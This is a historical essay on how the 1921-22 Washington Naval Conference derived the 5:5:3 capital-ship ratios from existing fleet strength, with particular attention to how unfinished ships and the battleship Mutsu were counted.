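# Freezing existing naval strength: the basis of the 1922 Washington capital-ship ratios

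## The capital-ship race of 1916 to 1921

The Washington Naval Conference met from 12 November 1921 to 6 February 1922 and produced the first treaty that put a working limit on the battle fleets of the great powers, signed by the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy. On the opening day, the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that the leading navies stop building battleships at once and keep fleets in proportion to what each already had. The treaty kept the main features of his plan. Salmond (1922), who was New Zealand's delegate, reports the eventual limits in *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments* as 525,000 tons of capital ships each for Britain and the United States, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy.

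Those tonnages are in a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3 for the three largest fleets. To derive a ratio from what the parties already hold, negotiators have to settle a baseline, meaning the date of the count and the rules for what it includes. Grandfathering is the practice of allocating shares of a limit in proportion to what each party holds or uses at the baseline. It is hard, almost by definition, on latecomers, which are states whose holdings at that date are small compared with what they could have built, or meant to build, later. Anyone who tried to cap the AI chips that states and firms may hold would face the same difficulty. How hard grandfathering was on latecomers in 1921 depends on how far each navy had got with its building by that autumn, and the three leading navies were at very different stages.

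### Ships and tons

Capital ships were battleships and battlecruisers, the largest and most heavily armed warships of the period. Salmond distinguishes them from "auxiliary" ships, which include light cruisers, destroyers, submarines and aircraft carriers. Battlecruisers carried battleship guns but gave up armour for speed. The American battleship *Maryland* displaced 32,600 tons, carried eight 16-inch guns and had a speed of 21 knots. The battlecruisers that the United States was building at the same time were designed for 35 knots, according to a March 1920 notice in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive.

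A ship's displacement is the weight of water it pushes aside when afloat, which equals the ship's own weight. Big guns, thick armour and powerful engines are heavy, so displacement in tons gives a rough idea of fighting power. *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921), which prints the opening-day addresses of the US President and his Secretary of State, reports that the American delegation's naval experts considered capital-ship tonnage a fair measure of navies' relative strength, since the smaller craft should bear a reasonable relation to it.

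The orthodox view, which the war had strengthened, was that battleships were the measure of a navy's power. Even Robert La Follette accepted this when he opposed a great naval bill in the US Senate in July 1916, a few weeks after the British and German fleets fought at Jutland. Five years later Leo Amery, who spoke for the Admiralty in the House of Commons, defended the view at length (Hansard, 1921). He argued that wartime battles had proved beyond dispute that a bigger, better armoured surface ship beats a lighter one. Submarines depended on concealment, he said, and new methods of detection had taken much of that away. He also argued that aircraft could not yet hit a moving ship with anything heavier than its armour was built to withstand, though he granted that the day of the "capital aircraft" might come.

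Many people in London thought the capital ship was already obsolete, including the Prime Minister, David Lloyd George, and the newspaper owner Lord Northcliffe, who called battleships probably useless. But Amery reported that the naval staffs of the other great powers had all agreed with the Admiralty that it was not. For a treaty, that agreement mattered more than whether they were right, because governments that meant to trade their ships against each other's needed a common unit, and the capital ship provided it.

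The unit was flawed because it ignored age. A ton of battleship from 1912 counted the same as a ton from 1921, although designers had learned a great deal in between, including about underwater protection against torpedoes. Amery told the Commons in March 1922 that the ships on American and Japanese slipways would have made the existing British fleet obsolete, perhaps powerless, as soon as they were completed. If he was right, a count of tons afloat in 1921 overstated Britain's strength.

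Nobody could close such a gap quickly. In May 1921, according to Hansard (1921), the Admiralty expected a new capital ship to take about three years from the signing of the contract, and it had not yet finished the designs. Congress authorised the American battleship *West Virginia* in 1916, but its builders at Newport News, Virginia, did not lay the hull until April 1920, according to West Virginia Archives and History's *Launching A Battleship*. They launched it on 19 November 1921, a week after Hughes spoke, with much of the work still to do. The British government's own dockyards had no slip that could take a ship the size of the battlecruiser HMS *Hood*, then the Royal Navy's newest capital ship. Lengthening two of the slips would have taken 20 months at one yard and 24 at the other, with men working day and night.

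In the August 1921 debate, the former Prime Minister H. H. Asquith guessed that the *Hood* had cost about £6 million. He expected four improved successors to cost not much less than £30 million together. The Royal Navy's entire net budget for that year was about £82 million.

### Three building programmes

The American programme came first. In December 1915 President Woodrow Wilson asked Congress for ten battleships and six battlecruisers over five years. According to Beiriger (2017), in *Building a Navy 'Second to None'*, the House of Representatives voted for only a single year's building, with five battlecruisers and no battleships. The Senate, debating after Jutland, restored all sixteen ships and shortened the schedule to three years. Wilson lobbied for the Senate's version and signed it on 29 August 1916. Beiriger finds a striking lack of agreement about what the ships were for. Some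 senators wanted a navy equal to Britain's, while others wanted a safe second place.

After the United States entered the war, Congress turned the shipyards over in July 1917 to destroyers and other craft for hunting German submarines. The 1916 act had required builders to start every ship before 1 July 1919. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Naval Race* (1938), the emergency work slowed the programme so much that some vessels missed the deadline, and Congress removed it a week later. Wilson had meanwhile asked for a second three-year programme, partly to press his allies at the Paris peace conference, and in April 1919 his adviser Edward House told the British that the President would consider suspending it. The first programme went ahead. Because of the wartime delay, a fleet that Congress had meant to have by 1919 was still on the slipways in 1921, and the United States had an enormous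 amount of half-finished tonnage when Hughes proposed to stop building.

By his account, one of the sixteen ships, a battleship, was complete. Two more battleships had been launched but were unfinished, and seven battleships and six battlecruisers were still on the slips. Some of the fifteen unfinished ships were between 60 and more than 80 per cent complete. The government had spent $332 million on them, according to Salmond, or about $22 million a ship.

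Japan's "eight-eight" plan called for eight battleships and eight battlecruisers, none more than eight years old. The age limit made it a standing commitment, because every ship would need replacing after eight years. The idea predated the war (Costlow 2022, *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*), but the money came later. The American proposal lists the ships by name and shows how far Japan had got. The battleship *Nagato* was in service. The *Mutsu* was afloat, but the Americans classed it as unfinished. Two battleships and two battlecruisers were under construction. The yards had gathered some material for two more battlecruisers, and the last eight of the sixteen ships existed only on paper.

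Britain, by contrast, stopped all new capital-ship construction at the Armistice, and by 1922 it had scrapped or otherwise disposed of nearly two and a half million tons of warships of every kind. Amery told the Commons that this was a naval holiday that nobody else had joined (Hansard, 1922). In August 1921 he had asked Parliament for four new battlecruisers, insisting that they were meant to replace worn-out ships, not to challenge anyone. The Admiralty ordered them that autumn, but no yard had laid a keel when the Americans called them the "4 new Hoods". The Americans put them at 172,000 tons together, or 43,000 each, although the design had by then reached 48,400 tons.

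| State of work, November 1921 | United States | Japan | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships in the programme | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Under construction | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| Keel not yet laid | 0 | 10 | 4 |

On 2 March 1921, the MP Viscount Curzon asked in the Commons how many capital ships embodying the lessons of the war each navy would have in 1924 and 1925 if building went on as planned. The Admiralty answered that in 1924 Britain would have one (the *Hood*), the United States eighteen and Japan eight (Hansard, 1921). In 1925 Japan would have eleven, and the British and American totals would be unchanged.

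The Admiralty's figure of eighteen is two more than the whole American programme, so it presumably counted two earlier battleships as modern. In August, apparently on a stricter test, Amery gave Japan only eight new ships by 1925, with eight more by 1928, and the United States twelve of over 43,000 tons, according to a cable in Papers Past's *Britain's Navy*. By then he was also asking for money, which gave him a reason to avoid low estimates of foreign fleets. Both counts assumed that the Americans and Japanese would finish every ship, and Curzon's other question, about the relative strength of the three navies as a whole, went unanswered. The Royal Navy still had the largest fleet at sea, but the United States led in ships to come, and no reasonable adjustment would close the gap between Britain's one modern ship and the American eighteen. Japan's programme lay mostly in the future.

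### Why the governments came to Washington

Hughes told the delegates that one building programme inevitably leads to another. This fairly describes the previous five years, but each government also had its own reasons for wanting to end the race.

Warren Harding, who succeeded Wilson in March 1921, had campaigned as a supporter of the big navy, but Congress was an obstacle. The economy was in recession, and Congress voted overwhelmingly for a resolution by Senator William Borah of Idaho calling on the President to invite Britain and Japan to a conference on cutting naval spending. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* describes Harding's calculations. He still wanted his six battlecruisers. An offer to stop building would satisfy voters if the other powers accepted it, and if they refused, he could blame them and ask Congress for the money again. A month before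 the conference, he told a friendly journalist off the record that the United States would race if they refused. He was in a position to say this because no other country could pay for a race as easily.

Lloyd George was worried about competing with the United States in shipbuilding, and in December 1920 he told colleagues that a decision to do so would be the biggest since 1914. Britain owed the Americans large war debts, on which they might demand harsher terms, and its gross domestic product fell by 9.7 per cent in 1921. Asquith thought it insane to let American building set the size of the British fleet. The government had also moved far from its old insistence on naval supremacy. In July 1921 the prime ministers of the Empire resolved that equality with any other navy was the minimum they needed. 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021) argues that the likely alternative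 for Britain was third place, which made formal parity look generous.

Japan was under the heaviest strain relative to its means. Its naval budget rose from about ¥85 million in 1915 to ¥484 million in 1921, when the navy alone took almost a third of national spending. The Auckland Star's *Japan's Big Fleet* (1921) reported in March that the Japanese parliament had passed a budget giving half the national revenue to the army and navy. Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who had won approval for the ships, said that the nation's wealth had not grown in step with the spending and that he was at his wit's end. He had also hinted publicly that the eight-eight fleet could be cut, calling it "not necessarily irreducible" in an interview that spring, preserved in Papers Past.

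The United States formally invited Britain, France, Italy and Japan to the conference on 11 August 1921, according to the Statistics Canada yearbook. The five countries were the principal victors of the war, and Hughes said that between them they controlled most of the world's armament. France and Italy were not in the race and had war damage to repair, but Britain did not want to be the only European state under a naval limit. Belgium, China, the Netherlands and Portugal also attended, for the talks on China and the Pacific, but had no part in the naval treaty.

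Germany and Russia, both naval powers before 1914, were absent from the Washington conference. Somogyi and Blanton (2022), in *The Washington Naval Treaty*, explain that the organisers left Germany out because they thought the Treaty of Versailles had already settled its disarmament. German crews had also already sunk most of their interned fleet at Scapa Flow, in Orkney, in June 1919. Russia had collapsed into civil war, as the U.S. Naval Institute notes, and was not invited.

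## The "stop now" proposal and existing strength as its rule

The American plan grew out of a request for advice in July 1921, when the Navy Department asked its General Board how to measure a navy and what would be a fair relation between the five navies coming to Washington. The Board was a group of senior officers that had advised the Secretary of the Navy since 1900. Two weeks later Hughes asked for a "yardstick" to govern a limit. According to Braisted (1991), in *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*, the Board proposed ceilings of 1,000,000 tons of capital ships each for the United States and Britain and 600,000 tons for Japan. This would have let the American fleet grow, and the three navies would have reached their ceilings largely by finishing ships they had already laid down.

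### The Navy's yardstick

The Board reasoned from what it thought the United States needed. It sent a questionnaire to 26 key officers. Nearly all of them wanted equality with Britain and a fleet at least twice the size of Japan's, and the Board agreed. It considered Japan's share fair if it was small enough for the United States to face a war with Japan confidently. If Britain and Japan kept their 1902 alliance, the Board wanted a fleet equal to both of theirs combined. It recognised that bases, merchant ships and shipyards all add to naval strength, but chose battleship tonnage as the measure because it was the simplest to count.

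Hughes pressed for lower figures, and in mid-October the Board came down to 809,600 tons, which was still far more than the United States had afloat. Theodore Roosevelt Jr., the Assistant Secretary of the Navy, later explained why he and Hughes could not use such a plan. In a 1937 letter quoted in Douglas's *The Submarine and the Washington Conference of 1921*, he complained that the Board had started from "naval needs" and so arrived at an increase. Roosevelt then consulted William Pratt, a captain on the Board whom he considered the Navy's ablest statesman, and by his account the two of them came up with existing strength as the basis. He was writing sixteen years later and may have given himself and Pratt too much credit, since Hughes had been demanding deeper cuts for weeks.

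When its civilian superiors told the Board to work out a plan that cancelled all construction in progress, it protested that the fifteen unfinished American ships had brought Japan to the conference table. It had a point, because a government that offers to scrap its best bargaining counter has to be sure of getting something in return. The Board drew up the plan anyway, on the condition that the other navies scrapped enough ships to leave a ratio of 10 to 10 to 5. Hughes kept the halt in construction and raised Japan's number to 6.

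### What Hughes proposed

Hughes kept the plan secret until he read it out to delegates who were expecting a speech of welcome. He began by recalling that the peace conferences at The Hague in 1899 and 1907 had produced only resolutions urging governments to study the limitation of arms. He said the time for investigations and statistics had passed, then named the ships that three navies would destroy. The National Interest quotes him as ending with the words "Preparation for offensive naval war will stop now." Dickinson College's *Washington Naval Conference* (2020) reports that some four hundred journalists were in the hall. The Associated Press (1921) reported that the plan went further than the keenest advocates of disarmament had dared to hope.

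The surprise attracted headlines, but it also helped the rule, because with a few weeks' notice each admiralty would presumably have prepared a case for making its own country an exception. In the foreword to *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (Goldstein and Maurer, 1994), a collection of essays by historians, Ernest May writes that the proposal and its instant popularity left the admirals powerless. Thomas Buckley, in the same volume, writes more cautiously that Hughes had made it difficult but not impossible for Britain and Japan to reject the plan outright. No other delegation brought its own plan, so from that day everyone argued about the American one.

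Hughes said that the American delegation had applied four principles:

1. The powers should abandon all capital-ship building programmes, "either actual or projected".
2. They should reduce their fleets further by scrapping some of the older ships.
3. They should have regard, in general, to the existing naval strength of each power.
4. They should measure strength by capital-ship tonnage and allot smaller warships in proportion.

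The principle about existing strength is loose. Its wording, "in general regard", sets no formula, and the speech did not include the calculation behind the ratio. The plan was exact, though. Within three months of an agreement, the three navies would consist of only 50 named capital ships, and none would build another for at least ten years. Hughes left France and Italy for later discussion because the war had distorted the strength of their fleets.

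After the holiday, a government could replace a capital ship once it was twenty years old, and could lay the keel of its successor when the old ship reached seventeen. Through replacement, the United States and Britain could each maintain up to 500,000 tons of capital ships, and Japan 300,000. No new ship could displace more than 35,000 tons, which The Spectator (1921) noted was less than the *Hood*.

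The American drafters also guarded against head starts on replacement ships. Yards could not make hull sections, engines or guns for a replacement until the government had authorised it. Each government had to tell the others when it authorised a ship, laid the keel and completed it. It also had to finish scrapping the old ship within three months of completing the new one. A navy could not get round its limit by buying warships abroad.

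| American proposal, 12 November 1921 | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships kept | 18 | 22 | 10 |
| Tonnage of ships kept | 500,650 | 604,450 | 299,700 |
| Capital-ship replacement tonnage | 500,000 | 500,000 | 300,000 |
| Cruisers and destroyers, tons | 450,000 | 450,000 | 270,000 |
| Submarines, tons | 90,000 | 90,000 | 54,000 |
| Aircraft carriers, tons | 80,000 | 80,000 | 48,000 |

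### The argument from existing strength

Why should present fleets decide future ones? Hughes gave his reasons in the speech, and gave them more bluntly later that month in a telegram to Charles Warren, the American ambassador in Tokyo. Admiral Katō had apparently told the press that Japan's geographical position entitled it to slightly more than 60 per cent of the other fleets, and perhaps to something near equality in purely defensive ships. Hughes's response, printed in the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, instructed Warren to do his utmost to keep the Japanese government from insisting on a change. Taken together, the speech and the telegram contain an argument that runs roughly as follows:

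1. Every state is as free to build as any other, and each can find grounds for doing so.
2. Governments have no agreed measure of national need, so a claim of need can support almost any number.
3. If one state gets a larger share by pleading need, the others will want more too, and the building starts again.
4. The powers therefore have to choose between competing and stopping where they are.

The step about measuring need is partly a reconstruction. Hughes dismissed arguments from "general assumptions of national needs" without explaining what was wrong with them, though his remark that each nation may find grounds for its action gives the reconstruction some support.

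He was right that every state was legally free to build, since no treaty limited any of the three fleets, but his claim was much weaker as a description of what they could afford. Buckley notes that many Americans believed neither Britain nor Japan had the money to finish its programme. On that view, Hughes was giving up a race that the United States would have won by a wide margin.

But the American lead was less secure than it looked. Congress had authorised the 1916 building programme and then grown reluctant to pay for it. Andrade, in *United States Naval Policy in the Disarmament Era, 1921-1937*, thinks the programme would probably never have been completed. Even if it had been, he argues, Japan would probably have built well past three-fifths of American battleship strength. Buckley estimates that if the United States, Britain and Japan had all completed their programmes, the ratio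 between them would have been 10:11:9 by 1928.

The wide disagreement among these forecasts supports Hughes's case for using existing strength. A negotiator who tried to base shares on the likely result of a race would have had to determine what Congress and the Japanese parliament would vote for over the next seven years, which nobody could do. But the forecasts also show how much the ratio depended on the date. Hughes's rule gave Japan six-tenths of American strength in 1921, and would have given it nine-tenths if the powers had stopped in 1928 with their programmes complete.

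Claims of need soon arose at the conference. Arthur Balfour, the head of the British delegation, accepted the proposed proportions three days after Hughes spoke. But according to The Spectator, he reminded his audience that the British Empire lived by its sea routes while the United States was "impregnable, solid, self-sufficient". Katō appealed to geography. The American General Board had its own geographical argument, because a fleet sent to defend the Philippines would have to cross 7,000 miles of ocean without a proper base at the far end.

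All of these claims were reasonable, but the American and Japanese ones were incompatible, so it would not have helped much even if a neutral expert had found a way to compare them. The American officers wanted a fleet large enough to beat Japan in the western Pacific. Japanese naval planners wanted at least 70 per cent of American strength so that they could be secure in those same waters. No pair of fleets could have satisfied both. This is a better argument against setting each navy's share by need than the one Hughes gave, since it would still hold if everyone agreed on how to measure need.

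Tonnage was open to a similar objection, however. *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties, April 1922* (1922), an article by an American naval critic reprinted by Teaching American History, argues that a battle fleet without a base in the Far East was powerless more than about 2,000 miles west of Hawaii, whatever its size, so a ratio of 5 to 3 on paper was no guide to strength near Japan. Braisted explains that American officers had the same complaint about Britain. They thought equal battle fleets would still leave Britain the greater sea power, because it had bases all over the world and five times as many large merchant ships fit for conversion into cruisers. If existing strength meant everything that would count in a war, it was almost as hard to measure as need. Hughes's practical answer was that nobody at the conference contested tonnage as the unit, which was probably enough for signing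 a treaty.

His prediction that claims of need would reopen the race came true for submarines. On 24 December he proposed that France, Italy and Japan keep the submarine tonnage they had, with 60,000 tons each for Britain and the United States. France had about 31,400 tons but said it needed 90,000 to protect its coasts and colonies. Balfour replied that if France built so many, Britain could accept no limit on the vessels used to hunt them. The rule of existing strength did not settle the dispute. The delegates gave up, as Douglas recounts, and the conference set no limit on the total tonnage of submarines, cruisers or destroyers.

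The prediction failed with Japan. Katō's government also argued from need, and the Americans found a way to meet part of the claim without changing the ratio. In early December, *The Ambassador in Japan (Warren) to the Secretary of State* reported that the foreign minister, Uchida, was willing to yield on the ratio as part of a general agreement on the Pacific that would include fortifications. Japan worried about American bases near its home waters, and a promise not to fortify them was worth more to it than a few extra points in the ratio might have been. So a plea of need does not have to restart shipbuilding. Hughes's claim holds up better if limited to pleas that change each navy's share.

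The powers had options besides the two he offered, competing or stopping at once. Under the General Board's original scheme, they could have finished the ships on the slips but laid no new keels after 11 November. Senator Borah had called in his resolution for building programmes to be cut by half. Buckley lists five courses open to the Harding administration, one of which was to leave the new ships unfinished and sign nothing. Halving the programmes would have favoured whoever had the largest one, and finishing the ships on the slips would have cost enormous sums and produced the fleets that the conference was meant to prevent. Stopping at once was cheaper. It also seemed to spare the delegates an argument about shares, since each navy would keep its place, though this depended on everyone agreeing what that place was.

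### Whether the ratio was found or chosen

Hughes insisted to Warren that his government had "not selected a ratio for Japan". He said it had counted the existing fleets plus the work already done on unfinished ships, which gave a result "nearer 10–5 than 10–6", and that he had offered 6 to be generous. The American calculation was 10 to 5.3. With the American fleet at 500,000 tons, rounding 5.3 up to 6 gave Japan an extra 35,000 tons, equivalent to one new battleship of the largest size the plan allowed.

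A good deal supports his account. The Navy wanted 10 to 5, and Hughes had a calculation that came close to justifying it. If he had been looking for a naval advantage, he could have announced 5.3 as the result of the arithmetic. Instead he gave Japan more than the count required and gave up the fifteen ships that his own admirals most wanted to finish. The critic of April 1922 fairly described a freeze when he complained that the treaty only prevented the battle fleets from growing and barely reduced their effective strength, because most of the ships being scrapped were too old to fight.

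The case for the other reading starts with what American officers wanted before the conference. According to Braisted, they insisted after the war on equality with Britain and a fleet at least one and two-thirds the size of Japan's, which is 5 to 5 to 3. The Board's first ceilings, of 1,000,000 and 600,000 tons, were already in that proportion, and the Board had based them on need. They do not fit its demand for twice Japan's strength, and Braisted does not explain the discrepancy. Goldstein and Maurer record that in February 1920 Admiral Robert Coontz, the Chief of Naval Operations, asked for a superiority of three to two, or 10 to 6.7. By the time of the conference, according to The National Interest, American planners would accept no more than 60 per cent for Japan. Pratt, who had helped to devise the rule of existing strength, wrote in late December that the ratio was "the Big Thing of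 this conference", and offered to resign if the United States departed from it. His attachment to the ratio would be strange if it were merely the result of a count of existing strength.

None of this proves that anybody fixed the result in advance, since an honest count can also produce the result the counter hoped for. But there was more than one honest way to count the fleets, and the General Board had worked out several in September.

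| What the count includes | Japanese strength for every 10 American | Japanese tonnage if the American fleet is 500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital ships in commission and under 20 years old | 6.8 | 340,000 |
| The same, without pre-dreadnoughts | 8.4 | 420,000 |
| Only ships under construction or authorised | 9.7 | 485,000 |
| Existing ships plus the finished part of unfinished ones | 5.3 | 265,000 |

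Pre-dreadnoughts were battleships of the kind that HMS *Dreadnought* made obsolete in 1906. The United States had a great many, so leaving them out raised Japan's share. Of the four counts, only the one that credited each navy with work in progress put Japan below 60 per cent, because American yards were much further along with their new ships than Japanese yards. The most obvious count, of ships in service that were not yet due for replacement, gave Japan 68 per cent, very close to the 70 per cent that Japanese planners demanded on security grounds.

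Japan's share depended heavily on how the Americans classed one ship. The ten Japanese ships on the list of ships to be kept came to almost exactly 60 per cent of the American tonnage. If the Americans had classed the *Mutsu* as finished, its 33,800 tons would have raised that share to about 67 per cent.

The Americans hardly relied on a count of existing ships to set Britain's ratio. At the start of 1919 the Royal Navy had about 1,000,000 tons of dreadnought battleships and battlecruisers in commission, and the United States Navy had some 400,000. Both fleets had changed by 1921, but even under the plan Britain would begin with a fifth more tonnage than the United States. The Americans accepted this because the British ships were older and more worn. The ratio of the ships kept was therefore nearer 5 to 6 to 3 for the United States, Britain and Japan. The British and American fleets would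 become equal only as replacements joined them, and not fully until about 1942.

Parity with Britain was a political decision, and London had in effect already made it when the Empire's prime ministers settled for equality that summer. Britain's 5 in the ratio was therefore a level to which it had agreed to shrink its fleet. Gamble, whose dissertation examines why Britain ceded parity, notes that scholars have usually emphasised the country's economic weakness.

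The Americans also applied the ratio to types of ship in which existing strength did not match it. They proposed 5 to 5 to 3 for cruisers and destroyers, for submarines and for aircraft carriers, and any navy below its allowance could build up to it. Japan had about 31,500 tons of submarines and could have built up to 54,000. Carriers were so new that the General Board had asked Congress earlier that year for two to experiment with. No navy had carrier strength worth freezing, so the proposed 80,000 tons for the United States and 48,000 for Japan can only have come from the battleship ratio.

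The proposal did freeze building, but it only partly based the fleet ratios on existing strength. The Americans disregarded Britain's current position and proposed equality, which both governments were ready to accept. Japan's existing strength could be put at anywhere from about 53 to 84 per cent of the American fleet's. Hughes chose 60 per cent, which was more than the half that the General Board wanted to allow but near the bottom of that range. He could defend it as generous only by counting the unfinished ships.

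## How unfinished ships were counted

Under the completion rule, an unfinished ship counted toward a navy's existing strength in proportion to the work already done on it. A week after Hughes spoke, the Australian Press Association explained in a cable, preserved in Papers Past's *Armaments*, that a ship 50 per cent complete counted as half a ship of its size. The battleship *West Virginia*, at 32,600 tons and about 60 per cent complete, would have added some 19,600 tons to American strength.

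Hughes gave no method for measuring the share of work done. One possible measure is the share of the total cost already spent. At its launch the *West Virginia* had cost $15 million and needed another $10 million, so by this measure it was 60 per cent complete, the same figure the press was using for its class. Measuring by weight of steel or months of labour might have given a different figure, and over fifteen American ships the differences could have added up to many tons.

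The Americans also had to decide when to start counting a ship, and they counted some before their keels were laid. Harding and Hughes include the battlecruisers *Atago* and *Takao* among Japan's ships under construction, although the yards had only gathered some of the material. For the same reason, Papers Past's *Smaller Navies* could list two of Britain's "new Hoods" as 10 per cent complete in early December, before their keels were laid either. The Americans did not count eight Japanese ships that existed only on paper.

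Hughes thought the case for the rule was obvious. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State of a Conversation with Ambassador Jusserand* (1921), he told the French ambassador that his government could not ignore construction that was "manifestly a part of her naval strength". The equally obvious objection is that a battleship without guns or engines has no strength, and under Hughes's own plan these ships would never gain any. The United States would therefore get a larger share of the permanent fleets because of ships it was about to destroy.

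The rule is easier to defend as a measure of how soon each navy would have grown stronger if the talks had failed. On that view, an American battleship that was 80 per cent complete mattered a great deal. But a straight percentage is a poor way to measure this, because such a ship would have been useless in a war the following week and worth nearly a whole ship in a war a year later, provided that Congress kept funding it.

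A completion rule also gives shipyards a reason to keep building until someone fixes the date of the count. Within a week of the speech, Japan launched the 39,900-ton *Kaga* in front of 30,000 people, although it was on the list for scrapping, and the United States launched the *West Virginia*. The Admiralty instead told its contractors on the Clyde that it would take on no further liability for the new battlecruisers. It had little to lose, since ships a tenth complete added very little to Britain's total under the rule. The American proposal let yards finish any cruisers, submarines and other small craft laid down by 11 November. It set no such date for capital ships, presumably because Hughes meant to scrap the unfinished ones and had already made his calculation.

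### What the naval experts disputed

The Japanese delegation did not accept that sum. It began with a count of its own, which 1914-1918-online gives as 147 for Britain and 70.5 for Japan against 100 for the United States. This suited its chief naval expert, Vice-Admiral Katō Kanji, who Goldstein and Maurer show was pressing for 70 per cent on strategic grounds. (He was a different man from the navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, who led the delegation.)

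In late November officers of the three navies met informally to go through the calculations. Hughes told the ambassador, Jules Jusserand, on 5 December that the officers had found "no important difference" in the figures. They disagreed about whether to count ships under construction and could not settle the question, so it went back to Hughes, Balfour and Katō Tomosaburō.

On 30 November a correspondent reported a rumour circulating in Washington (preserved in Papers Past) that Katō had formally presented the experts' findings to support a ratio of 10 to 10 to 7. The State Department called this inaccurate, though officials admitted to the press that the matter had passed from the experts to the "Big Three". Warren reported that Uchida had told the Privy Council in Tokyo that the delegation had taken over the ratio from the naval experts.

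Hughes had a reason to make the quarrel sound narrow, since he was calming an ambassador who feared that the three powers would settle some principle at France's expense. But the tonnages in the American proposal alone are enough to support his account. Leaving out the unfinished American ships and counting one Japanese battleship as finished gives a ratio close to Japan's 70 per cent.

### The ratio worked five ways

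For each navy, the proposal gives the tonnage of the ships to keep, the older ships to scrap, and the new ships, counted as if complete. These figures are 500,650, 227,740 and 618,000 tons for the United States, and 299,700, 159,828 and 289,100 tons for Japan. The first two figures add up to each navy's completed fleet, which is 728,390 tons for the United States and 459,528 tons for Japan.

| What the count includes | What it leaves out | Japan, tons | United States, tons | Japan as a share of the United States |
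|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed ships only | Every unfinished ship, including the *Mutsu* | 459,528 | 728,390 | 63% |
| Completed ships, with the *Mutsu* as complete | The other 6 new Japanese ships and all 15 American ones | 493,328 | 728,390 | 68% |
| Completed ships and all listed new ships at full tonnage | The 8 Japanese ships that existed only on paper | 748,628 | 1,346,390 | 56% |
| Ships to be kept and all listed new ships at full tonnage | The older ships due for scrapping, and the 8 paper ships | 588,800 | 1,118,650 | 53% |
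| Listed new ships alone, at full tonnage | Both completed fleets, and the 8 paper ships | 289,100 | 618,000 | 47% |

Counting the *Mutsu* alone changes the ratio by nearly five percentage points. The General Board's September figure for ships in commission, 6.8 to 10, is higher than the 63 per cent in the table, so the Board must have counted a somewhat different set of ships.

The completion rule needs a percentage for every ship, which none of these counts provides. One can still work backwards from the American figure of 5.3 to 10, assuming that the Americans used the same lists of completed ships. If the *Mutsu* counted at 98 per cent and Japan's other six new ships at nothing, the fifteen American ships would have to average about a third complete. If those six Japanese ships averaged a fifth, the American average would have to be nearly a half. Either average seems possible, since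 the most advanced American ships were more than 80 per cent finished.

If both navies' new ships had been equally close to completion, Japan's share would have been at least about 56 per cent, the figure with all of them finished. With the older ships still counted, the share could be 53 per cent only if the Americans had completed a larger proportion of the work on their new ships than the Japanese had on theirs.

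The rule also helped to justify parity with Britain. On the same lists, Britain's completed ships came to 1,015,825 tons, 39 per cent more than the American total, although some of the older ones had already gone for scrap. Crediting the United States with a third of its unfinished tonnage, and Britain with a tenth of the tonnage of its four new ships, reduces the British lead to about 11 per cent, and crediting the United States with half eliminates it.

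Papers Past's *Limited Navies* reports that on 29 November American officials told reporters they had tried a series of formulae, which put Japan at 45 to 60 per cent of American strength, and that the United States had generously accepted the highest figure. The cable gives only the two ends of the range. Counting completed ships alone gives Japan 63 per cent on the proposal's own figures, which is above that range, so the officials must have left that method out, along with the General Board's counts of 68, 84 and 97 per cent. Comparing the new ships alone gives a result near the bottom of the range, but it ignores every battleship then at sea.

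Japan's choice of which unfinished ships to count was equally convenient. Its experts could get near 70 per cent of American strength only by giving full credit for a battleship that was 98 per cent complete and none for American ships that were more than 80 per cent complete.

### The dispute over the *Mutsu*

The *Mutsu* was 98 per cent complete, so the completion rule credited Japan with 33,124 of the ship's 33,800 tons. Counting the ship as finished would have made little difference to the ratio, but it would have kept the *Mutsu* off the scrap list, because Hughes proposed to scrap whatever was still under construction.

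The Japanese navy commissioned the *Mutsu* in late October 1921, less than three weeks before the conference opened. If press reports that the ship was 98 per cent complete were right, the navy commissioned it before the yard had finished, and the approaching conference very likely contributed to the hurry. The American proposal described the ship as "launched". Japanese newspapers replied that it was in commission, and so in the same position as the one ship of the 1916 programme that the Americans meant to keep.

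How firmly Japan would have held out over the *Mutsu* is uncertain. The modern naval-history website Navy General Board calls Japan's position non-negotiable, but in late November semi-official Japanese sources were telling reporters that there was no risk of a final breakdown even if the Americans insisted on scrapping the ship. Tokyo accepted the 60 per cent ratio in December without conditions, according to Papers Past's *The Naval Ratio*. Katō pleaded for the *Mutsu* separately, citing the intense feeling about it throughout Japan. Hughes may have conceded a ship he could have had scrapped, though the Japanese government badly needed something to show for accepting the ratio.

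The *Mutsu* posed a difficulty because it was very new. The original plan had left each navy with one recent ship of the most powerful kind: the *Hood* for Britain, the *Maryland* for the United States and the *Nagato* for Japan. Keeping the *Mutsu* would give Japan two. Hughes, Balfour and Katō met privately from 12 to 14 December to deal with this. They treated ships designed in light of the battle of Jutland as a separate class. On the first day Hughes warned that if Japan kept the *Mutsu*, the United States and Britain would "have to build".

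On 13 December Hughes proposed to finish two American battleships, the *Colorado* and the *Washington*. Balfour objected that Britain had nothing to match them, since even the *Hood* was a pre-Jutland design that the builders had altered as far as they could. He asked for two of the huge battlecruisers that the Admiralty had ordered that autumn, and offered to scrap more old ships in return. Katō had no instructions on the point but took the risk of agreeing. Hughes refused because ships that large would have upset the calculated parity between Britain and the United States. He wanted any new British ship to stay within 35,000 tons.

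The next day Balfour offered to give up four battleships of the *King George V* class for his two large ships. Britain had only three, because a mine had sunk the fourth early in the war. Hughes at first wanted the battlecruiser *Tiger* as well. Balfour then gave up the larger design and accepted two new ships of 35,000 tons in exchange for the three *King George V*s and the battleship *Erin*. Hughes read out the agreement to the naval subcommittee on 15 December.

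A few details changed afterwards. Hughes preferred to complete the ships on which the most money had been spent, so the *West Virginia* replaced the *Washington*. The treaty text on ibiblio lists the *Thunderer* instead of the *Erin*. Japan gave up the *Settsu*, a battleship listed as ten years old in the treaty's replacement table, to keep the *Mutsu*.

| Capital ships, tons | United States | Britain | Japan |
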